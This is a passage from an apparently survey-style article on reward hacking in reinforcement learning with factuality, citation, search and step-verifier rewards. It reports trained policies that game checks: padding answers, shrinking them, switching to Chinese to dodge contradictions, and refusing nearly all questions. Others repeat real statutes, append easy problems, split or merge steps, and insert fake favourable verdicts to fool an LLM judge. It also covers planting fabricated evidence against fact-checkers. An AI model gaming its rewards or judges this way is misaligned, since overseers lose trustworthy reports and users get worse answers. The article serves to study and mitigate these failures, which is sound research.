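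The researchers also trained all five methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored them the same way. Only two results were clearly better than the untrained model's. One was an artifact of FAITH's extremely short answers. The other was a gain of 0.017 for FactGRPO on biographies, after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. That score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the number of supported claims. The researchers trained each method only once, and with less computation than the original papers used.

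For FactGRPO the two sets of results are far apart:

| | Published result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Biographies, supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact questions, precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Alpaca-Fact questions, supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

This is weak evidence against the original result. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Because of these limits, they had predicted a gain far below the published one. The average reward barely changed, so the policy had learned little. Their first run also left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave similar results.

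Some answers from the first run repeat the Leon Wildes pattern. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the accuracy term and zero for relevance. Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

Amatya and colleagues found at least one supported but irrelevant claim in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which they describe as reward hacking. Their other figures support a narrower conclusion, because such claims appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from every method that answered at length, whatever its reward, with FactGRPO at the bottom of that range. The untrained model also padded its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims cut an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of them, compared with 1.1 from each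 of FactGRPO's. A language model labeled the claims, and it probably marked too many as irrelevant. In a sample where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

So the short training run doesn't seem to have taught the policy to pad. But the opportunity is there from the start, because the policy already pads over a third of its biographies and the checker correctly passes the padding. This is a very high exposure in the sense of the previous section. Chen and colleagues' runs without a relevance term show what can happen with longer training.

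A more accurate checker would not help here. In the same human sample, the annotators confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, partly because VeriScore gives a true claim with no retrieved evidence the same label as a false one. This reward therefore encourages a policy to state well-documented facts rather than obscure ones, even when the obscure ones answer the question.

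### A checker that is too neutral and one that is too generous

Labeling can fail too, and Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, tried to isolate its effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical questions using a search tool, and changed only the checker in the reward:

$$R = r\,(1+\varphi) + P, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

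Here *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer matches a reference, and *P* is a penalty of 0.5 for missing answer tags or 0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. The term φ is the mean of *p* × *s* over the answer's K claims, where *p* is the checker's confidence and *s* is 1 if the evidence supports the claim, 0 if it is neutral and −1.5 if it contradicts the claim.

Ji and colleagues multiplied the terms so that good support could not make up for a wrong answer. Their formula does not fully prevent this, because a sixth of *r* depends only on length. Any answer of 80 characters or more has an *r* of at least 0.17, however wrong it is, and full support doubles that to 0.33.

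The four checkers differ in how they split an answer into claims and label those claims. Support is the share of claims labeled as supported. Similarity is BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with a reference answer's. The untrained model's similarity score was 0.538.

| Checker | Splits claims by | Labels claims with | Support | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Sentence | Probabilities from Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
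| Classifier | Sentence | A small model trained on clinical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Probabilities from Meditron-3-8B | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |

The likelihood checker labeled over 97% of claims neutral regardless of the evidence, which made φ nearly zero for every answer. Since GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers, the policy could neither learn from the checker nor exploit it. Part of the cause was that the pipeline cut search results off after 256 tokens (word fragments). Raising the limit to 768 increased the support rate from 0% to 35.7%.

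The GPT checker did give a signal, and the policy repeatedly found shortcuts. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, one trained policy replied in a single sentence that it might not, but that one should avoid eating them. The checker found one claim in this answer and judged it supported.

Ji and colleagues then added the length penalty, which brought answers back up to 216 characters, but 98% of them came without any search. A bonus of 0.1 for searching fixed that but shortened the answers again, to 141 characters. Next they limited searches, checks and turns according to each question's difficulty, and 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese. The researchers think answering in Chinese helped because the checker, whose prompt was in English, was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese text. An instruction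 to answer in English stopped the switch to Chinese. With all the fixes in place, support reached 100% and similarity 0.601, about the same as with the plain classifier.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one. The evidence for this is thin:

- They ran each setup once, and they acknowledge that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 is within the noise. Doubling or halving the classifier's weight changed its similarity score by more than 0.05.
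- The likelihood checker, which had no effect on the reward, produced answers about as good as the best of the others.
- The paper also gives two figures for support with the classifier, 54.0% in the main results and 80.1% in a later comparison, so the contrast with 86.1% may be much smaller than it looks.
- When the researchers used the same classifier to train Qwen3-4B, support was 85.3% and the policy took none of the shortcuts.

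High support is therefore not enough to cause hacking. The sequence of shortcuts is better evidence than the ranking of checkers, because the changes in behavior were too large to be noise. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they blocked one exploit and another soon replaced it.

### Scores that rise as answers shrink

The formula for the mean verdict helps explain the short answers. Suppose an answer makes five claims. The checker supports three with a confidence of 0.9, finds one neutral, and finds one contradicted with a confidence of 0.8. The mean verdict is (2.7 + 0 − 1.2)/5 = 0.30. Dropping the contradicted claim raises it to 2.7/4 = 0.68, which is what the developers want. Dropping the neutral claim as well raises it to 0.90, even though that claim may be true and useful. Dropping two of the three supported claims then leaves the mean unchanged, so a single safe claim scores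 as well as a fuller answer, with less risk.

Dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims rewards the policy for saying less. FactGRPO avoids this by adding 1 to the total. Chen and colleagues did so to prevent division by zero, but the change also means that one supported claim out of one earns only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 earn 0.98. This removes the incentive to give very short answers, but it can reward the policy for padding answers with more claims than the question calls for.

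Refusals are an extreme case of the same problem. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the policy has probability *p* of being right, answering yields 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining yields more reward whenever *p* is below two-thirds. A small model falls below that threshold on nearly all obscure questions.

Amatya and colleagues saw this happen in four of their KnowRL runs, which ended with the policy declining 97% to 100% of questions. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, and the other two skipped the paper's initial fine-tuning. With that fine-tuning and the paper's learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%, but the fine-tuning wasn't enough to prevent the problem at the higher learning rate. In a separate check, the initial fine-tuning had cut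 refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, so it may help partly by leaving fewer refusals for training to reinforce.

KnowRL's released model shows how a benchmark can hide the same behavior. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, roughly as published. But the score leaves out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of responses, while correct answers fell from nine to two.

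Short answers can also have causes other than reward hacking. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies in the common test, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography. Its biographies had shrunk from 274 words to three during supervised fine-tuning on short answers, before reinforcement learning began, and they stayed at three. To tell whether a reward caused a change, developers need to measure the policy at the start of reinforcement learning, not just before all training.

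### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed the claim extraction and the average. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. For each training question, they collected up to ten web pages in advance, using a reference answer as the search query. During training, the pipeline picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer against them in one pass. This was two to four times faster than checking claims one at a time.

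Padding can't raise this reward, because an answer with no contradictions already gets the maximum, and extra claims can only add to the risk of a contradiction. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of avoiding one, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and an answer with twenty passes 36% of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and two alternatives, VeriScore and a language model that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The first two columns below show errors, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

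| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points. Training with VeriScore reduced errors in long answers almost as much as Binary RAR did, but it greatly lowered AlpacaEval scores, and the researchers again found irrelevant facts and vague, safe generalities in the answers.

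The comparison probably overstates Binary RAR's advantage, for two reasons. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, their VeriScore reward had no relevance term, so it resembles the versions of FactGRPO that Meta's researchers had already found inadequate, not the one they recommend. Chen's team also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, which suggests the rule didn't apply to it, so some of the difference may come from when each run ended.

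Further tests suggest that the all-or-nothing design matters. When the same verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead, the policy learned to write in the style the verifier rated highly. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy drifted toward less relevant facts. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a 50% cutoff also lowered answer quality.

Binary RAR does not reward detail, so it could make answers less informative. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the net loss was in wrong claims. The loss of correct answers was larger on short questions. The reward treats "I don't know" as a success, and when the instructions allowed that answer, the trained model gave it to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure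 subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so training had not removed the knowledge.

The answers stay informative mainly because of a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the policy again learned to give very short answers, which were safe, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward itself includes nothing, such as a rubric, that favors complete answers, so developers have to find a penalty strength that works for their own model.

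The verifier also misses some false claims because it checks only for contradictions. An invented detail passes if none of the retrieved passages mentions the subject, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. Chen, Asai and colleagues accepted this so that a failed search would not penalize true statements. In their results, the policy made far fewer false claims overall, but a policy that learned to confine its false claims to poorly documented subjects could still receive the full reward.

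A later comparison found no clear advantage for either kind of reward. *Only Say What You Know* reports scores that combine precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with a VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and 68.1 with Binary RAR. Qwen3-8B's biography score only went from 39.9 to 40.1 with Binary RAR, though it should have risen clearly if the reward had removed false claims and kept the true ones, as in the original experiment. These runs were baselines for a competing method, which may have been tuned more carefully. Still, the results suggest that the gains from a factuality reward depend at least as much on the model and the training setup as on whether the reward is continuous or all-or-nothing.

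## Exploiting retrieval and citation checks

In most of the fact-checking experiments, the pipeline gathered the evidence, but research agents often choose their own. In DeepRubric, for example, the checker reads only snippets that the policy found and cited. The policy can therefore raise its reward by choosing convenient evidence as well as convenient claims. If four of five retrieved pages contradict a claim and the policy cites only the fifth, which supports it, a checker that reads only cited text will correctly judge that the page supports the claim and pass it.

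### Four things a citation check can test

A check can test whether a source exists, whether the policy retrieved it, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is relevant to the question. The policy can often pass one of these tests easily if the next one is missing.

| The check confirms that the source | A cheap way to pass if the check stops there |
|---|---|
| exists | Cite a well-known source over and over without reading it |
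| came from the policy's own search | Run any search and attach a result to an unrelated claim |
| supports the claim | Copy a sentence from a page and cite that page, whatever the question was |
| matters to the question | Cite a relevant page that happens to be wrong or one-sided |

Without a citation check, the policy can invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models at several stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% after post-training, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether they were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.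 An evaluator that doesn't check citations would therefore reward fabrication, but the study never varied a training reward, and Naboulsi notes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results.

Plain code can check whether a cited source exists and whether it was retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes an agent that finds the paper a passage should cite and must choose its final answer from papers it has already retrieved from Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. *DR Tulu* includes a reward for the share of cited identifiers that match stored search results.

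Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a model that reads the cited text. The judges in DR Tulu and in Zhu and colleagues' DeepRubric also rate the cited text's relevance to the claim, but not whether the claim helps to answer the question. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where the retrieved evidence contained the correct answer, "Rob Davies", and the model cited the right document but described the Department of Trade and Industry and never named Davies. As in the Leon Wildes example, only a separate measure of whether the answer addresses the question would catch this.

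### Credit for searching and citing

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, trained a 4-billion-parameter research agent with a reward that tests some of these properties much more strictly than others. They based the setup on DR Tulu but kept the rubrics fixed. The reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

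$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{id}}, \qquad R_{\text{search}} = \min(n/3,\ 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of tool calls, so any three calls earn full search credit. *R*<sub>id</sub> is the share of cited identifiers that a tool returned, so it catches invented identifiers but does not check what the source says. *F*₁ is a judge's rating of how well the cited snippets match the claims. The format term gives 0.5 for a finished answer, 0.3 for including a citation and 0.2 for making a tool call.

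A policy that runs three arbitrary searches and writes one irrelevant sentence citing something it retrieved earns 0.24 before any evaluator reads the sentence: 0.1 for searching, 0.1 for format and 0.04 for the valid identifier. A rubric score of 0.34 would add the same amount. If the policy copies the sentence from the cited snippet, the judged citation score can add another 0.06. Developers can also turn that judge off in the code, in which case the identifier check determines the whole citation term and the policy can earn 0.30 without writing anything true.

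This shows a limited incentive. An honest answer that searches three times and cites properly earns the same side credit as the empty answer, plus its rubric score, so the empty answer never beats a good one that follows the format. The side terms matter most on questions where every attempt gets a rubric score near zero, because they then determine which attempt GRPO reinforces.

Terzolo and colleagues report no exploitation of this reward. Their agent averaged about 3.9 tool calls per attempt, slightly more than it needed for full search credit, but this average doesn't show whether it searched to earn the credit or because the task took about four calls. The reward hack they do describe comes from a different benchmark, ScienceWorld, where a model could earn partial credit for classifying an object without running the required experiment.

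Policies have exploited similar rewards elsewhere:

- In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trained a model to use chemistry tools, one reward gave credit for making the required calls and charged nothing for extra ones. The policy made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough, and 97% of attempts used up the call budget without an answer. Adding a precision term brought the average down to about three calls, and every attempt then finished.
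- The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026) gave a search agent a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The policy learned to collect it by guessing without using any tools, so they removed the bonus.
- In *SAGE* (2025), a policy that was supposed to rewrite search queries copied the original query instead, because a modern retriever already did well with it. The researchers added a penalty for exact copies.

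*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists several rewards for extra searches. Gating makes these rewards safer, as it did for OpenReward's tool-use bonus. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies its search bonus by the answer's score and caps it at 15% of that score. *SAAS* (2026) goes further for questions that need a search, penalizing a correct attempt for every search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.

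### Making a call without using the result

Even when the search bonus depends on a correct answer, a policy can recall the answer from memory, run a search it doesn't use, and collect both rewards. Rufus-Air's current reward checks that tool calls ran but not that the answer depends on them, and its developers audit transcripts for such cases.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. It reports that an agent trained only on format and final answers concentrated its calls on fewer tools as training went on. That is evidence of poor tool choice, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored the results, since an agent can rely on one tool and still read everything it returns.

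Their remedy tests whether the policy's judgment depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. After each tool call, the policy has to declare whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite them. On a sampled step, the training code replaces the cited text with text on another topic and measures how far the policy's probability of declaring "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7. If the policy had declared the results unhelpful, the code instead inserts a plausible passage on the right topic and rewards a rise in that probability.

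A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 67.2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, compared with 61.7 for an agent with the same tools and an ordinary reward. The new agent was also fine-tuned differently at the start and received an extra reward for answers that the cited evidence supports, so the higher score can't be attributed to the swapping test alone. The test measures only the declaration, so a policy could pass by recognizing whether a passage is on topic, and the inserted passages don't have to be true.

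### Real statutes, cited again and again

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, ran a controlled test of a reward for citing sources that exist. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Chinese court cases, then trained it with GRPO on rewards for the legal tasks plus one extra reward, the share of statute citations in its reasoning that were authentic. A citation counted as authentic if the name and number matched a real statute and the quoted words appeared in its official text. The formula counted each mention separately, so citing the same statute five times counted as five authentic citations.

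In one run, the extra reward stayed on throughout. In another, the researchers tested the model on separate development cases at regular intervals. When the best score stopped improving, they switched the reward off and returned to the best checkpoint. The law score in the table measures how well the model applied the statutes.

| Training | Law score | Authenticity reward | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
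|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Reward scheduled | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, authenticity rose by 0.392 and the law score by only 0.002. Citations per response roughly quadrupled, as did mentions of each relevant statute, so repetition accounts for nearly all the extra citations.

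The researchers explain that repeating real statutes dilutes the false ones. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this explains most of the rise in the reward. Before this training, about 1.5 of the 3.18 citations were false. If that number had stayed the same while the total rose to 12.46, the reward would be about 0.88. The actual reward of 0.934 corresponds to about 0.8 false citations, so the policy probably also learned to make fewer of them. Counting each statute once would remove the gain from repetition, but the policy could still pad its reasoning with different real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

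Scheduling kept the citation count close to its starting value and gave the highest law score, but the gain of 0.012 is small, and part of it may come from returning to the best checkpoint. In the main experiments, which used six extra rewards, scheduling raised the average benchmark score from 0.7671 to 0.7786, but only to 0.7718 without returning to earlier checkpoints. The method also needs development cases with known answers, which developers of open-ended research agents often don't have.

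### Citation-aware rubric rewards

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that covers all four properties, called citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). They used it to train search agents on long questions with short answers.

One training question begins with a charity that raises money for three health organizations. It leads through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway, then asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on final answers ignored the charity and the hospital, started from the highway, and correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. A reward for correct answers gives this shortcut the same score as a full solution.

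The same habit failed on a harder question, which asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. The agent never identified the spy. It guessed that the journalist was David Ignatius and cited an encyclopedia page that calls him American. The page supported the claim about Ignatius's nationality, but the correct answer to the question was Australian.

CaRR checks the path to the answer in four steps:

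1. Before training, a language model splits the question into short factual statements, with placeholders for the hidden entities, such as the charity and the city.
2. Once the agent has answered, a judge looks for the name of each hidden entity in the final response. A statement fails if any of its entities has no name.
3. The training code collects what the agent saw on the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement. An invented page contributes no text. The code uses at most 20 cited pages, to stop the agent from citing huge numbers of them.
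4. The code links statements that share an entity and keeps only those that connect, directly or through other supported statements, to the agent's final answer.

The rubric reward is the number of statements kept divided by the number in the question. The total reward for an attempt is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha\,C\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

where *C* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r* is the rubric reward, *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest rubric reward in the group, and α is 0.3. Suppose a question has ten statements and a correct attempt names the entities in eight, cites support for six and connects four. Its rubric reward is 0.4. If the best attempt in the group scored 0.8, the total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. When every attempt in a group is correct, the quality of the chain decides which ones training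 reinforces.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the full reward and with parts of it changed. They averaged results over four search benchmarks, including BrowseComp, and a separate model graded the answers against known solutions.

| Reward | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| Correct answers only | 14.7 | 28.7 |
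| Full CaRR | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Without the entity step | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Without the connection step | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Removing the connection step lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents that learned to find entities matching single statements but unrelated to the final answer. The table records only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often that happened. Rewarding the citations of wrong answers lowered accuracy even more, to below that of a model trained with no rubric reward. This strongly supports making citation credit depend on a correct answer, at least where developers know the correct answer.

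A 30-billion-parameter model improved similarly, from an average of 37.6 before reinforcement learning to 43.0 with CaRR, compared with 37.0 when the reward counted only correct answers. On a set of BrowseComp questions, its number of connected statements rose from 4.5 to 5.2 out of about ten, while it cited only slightly more pages per answer (4.3 instead of 3.8), so there is no sign that it was inflating its citations.

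The researchers also checked the judge by hand on ten attempts. It made 3 errors on 128 hidden entities (97.7% accuracy) and 8 errors on 164 statements (95.1%). These attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the judge stayed as accurate once the policy had trained against it.

### When the evidence itself is false

Neither CaRR nor the other citation checks described here verify that the text of a cited page is true, so false evidence can reach the judge even when every component works as designed.

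*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily an outside attacker could mislead two automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact. Both split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the results. The researchers took real-world claims that each system had judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact, and added fabricated evidence to the collection that the system searched. The simulated attacker could see the system's original verdict and explanation but not its internal design.

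Adding fabricated items equal to 1% of the genuine ones, or about eight per claim, reversed 42.4% of verdicts by the fact-checker DEFAME and 46.0% of those by InFact. Adding 8% reversed 63.6% and 59.9%. Planting direct instructions to the model was much less effective, reversing 19.3% and 16.1% of verdicts at the 1% level. A filter that removed suspiciously similar documents cut the main attack's success rate to about 26% on both systems, while rewording the claims barely helped. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so current fact-checkers may do better.

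The systems' explanations helped the attacker. When He and colleagues stopped using them to decide which parts of a claim to target most heavily, success at the 1% level fell to 34.6% and 33.6%. In a reward pipeline, a policy that can see the checker's explanations gets similar information.

Search agents face the same problem on the open web. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) warns that an agent may reject an instruction hidden in a page and still repeat the page's made-up evidence. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent's reasoning relied mainly on a fake document, even when its answer is correct. A reward based only on final answers would reinforce that reasoning.

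In all three studies, the false evidence came from outside attackers, not from a policy in training. A policy that can only read the web can't plant a page, though one that can also post or edit might. Even a read-only policy could learn to search for existing pages that agree with its false claims. CaRR limits the benefit of doing this because it gives no reward for a wrong final answer. Open-ended reports usually have no known answer to compare with, and a false claim with a real, relevant and supportive citation would pass all four tests.

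## Exploiting critics and step-by-step verifiers

Proofs and long calculations often cite no outside text to check them against, so developers evaluate the reasoning itself with critics or process reward models, which mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Both can catch errors that a check of the final answer would miss, but they also give the policy new ways to raise its score, because it decides how many steps to write and where each one begins.

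### Three exploits of a step-by-step verifier

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter verifier for mathematics trained without known answers. A larger model checked each sample solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. These labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The trained verifier explains and marks each step, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tried several ways of turning the verifier's verdicts into a reward.

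The simplest reward used only the verifier's final verdict, and the policy learned to exploit it by appending an easier problem and solving that. One question asked how many minutes a walk takes. The policy answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then added and correctly solved an unrelated exercise, multiplying a matrix by −½. The verifier gave the whole response the full reward of 1. In training, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A format rule fixed this by allowing a reward only if the response contains exactly one answer block and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

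A second reward also gave credit for individual steps:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here the verifier marks *k* of the *n* steps as correct, and *y* is 1 if its final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose a solution is wrong, the verifier's final verdict is no, and two of the solution's four steps pass. The reward is 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20. If the policy keeps the two wrong steps but splits the rest of the work into 18 trivial steps that all pass, the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, even though the answer is still wrong.

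Splitting can't raise a rejected solution's reward above an accepted one's, because rejected solutions earn at most 0.4 and accepted ones at least 0.6. Splitting matters most when the verifier gives every solution in a group the same verdict, because GRPO then magnifies small differences in reward, as it does with low-weighted side terms. In a group of 16 solutions, the size Rahman and colleagues used, a padded solution that earns 0.36 while the rest earn 0.20 gets an advantage of 3.75.

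The policy learned to split its work into more steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80, and took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer at training step 270. This reward produced the lowest test accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

Long solutions also made the verifier less reliable. Step counts grew under another reward too, Selective Advantage, which reinforces only the correct steps of above-average solutions and discourages only the incorrect steps of below-average ones. The verifier then marked so few steps as incorrect that this filtering had almost no effect.

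The third exploit was to merge the whole solution into one step. Global Step-Reward gives each step in a *K*-step solution 1/*K* if it is correct and −1/*K* otherwise. The training code subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward, then credits each step with the total for itself and all later steps. Suppose the average is 0.2. In a fully correct four-step solution, the first step gets 4 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 0.2 and the last gets 0.05. If the policy puts the same text inside a single pair of step tags, that single step gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

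Rahman and colleagues name step penalties as the fix for splitting and merging steps, but they don't define these penalties. The reward behind their main result avoids the problem by combining the final verdict with the format rule and giving no separate credit for steps. Training with it gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% with a reward based on the known answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, but averaging over 16 attempts per problem gives a similar gap, 45.2% against 41.4%.

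A verifier that marked steps without explaining its verdicts reached only 44.1%, so the written explanations seem to matter. Once a simple rule blocked the easiest exploit, the verifier that had driven accuracy almost to zero became a better training signal than known answers. One possible reason is that a verifier can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, whereas an answer check rewards it.

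When developers know the correct answers, they can prioritize the answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that when a process reward model supplied the whole reward, its scores rose quickly while final-answer accuracy stayed nearly flat. One high-scoring response had a neat step-by-step layout but made a basic reasoning error. VeriGate uses step scores only when the answer check gives no learning signal, for example because every answer in the group is wrong, and this made hacking much less of a problem. But under a reward like Rahman and colleagues' second one, splitting steps raises the reward most in those same groups, so the choice of step formula still matters.

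### Citing every possible reason

Rahman and colleagues could measure whether final answers were right, but not how many steps in each training solution were truly correct. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can exactly measure the equivalent of step correctness. A 4-billion-parameter policy explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the program can list every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cites).

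One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score. If three features settle a decision and the explanation cites those three and five others, this grader gives full marks, even though precision is 3/8 and the exact score is about 0.55.

The policy learned to cite more features. By the end of training, the flawed grader's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.871. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a word limit would not have caught the padding. The flawed grader did harm in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied.

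Arunkumar and colleagues also had a language model read the explanations and pick out the cited features, while keeping the exact formula. This did no measurable harm. The missing precision term caused the problem, just as the lack of a penalty for extra steps caused step splitting.

### Adding a critic to the pipeline

A critic can give a judge information that the judge would not have found alone. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to the setup in which their Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy had learned to fool a weaker, frozen judge on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only as a held-out audit.

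In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward *r* is the share of votes in favor. In the debate condition, the policy also acts as a critic. It reads the solution, but not the hidden reasoning behind it, and writes a critique for the judge. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, so if six of eight votes favor the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles.

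| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers, or about two percentage points. More importantly, the policy's accuracy and the judge's reliability held up through many more training steps with a critic than with the judge alone. Developers who lack correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train past that point.

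The baseline solver used crude tricks, inserting comments into its answers that imitated a favorable verdict from the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one puzzle about letters in an in-box, the solver gave a wrong answer, wrote that the critic could find no flaws, and called the problem an "easy win", and the judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

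With a critic, the solver's late answers did not show these tricks, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. In one problem, it assumed that a quantity could reach a lower bound. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the relevant equation has only one real root at that value, but the problem requires three. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the solution.

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. The starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, which may explain the difference.

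### How the critic hacked the judge

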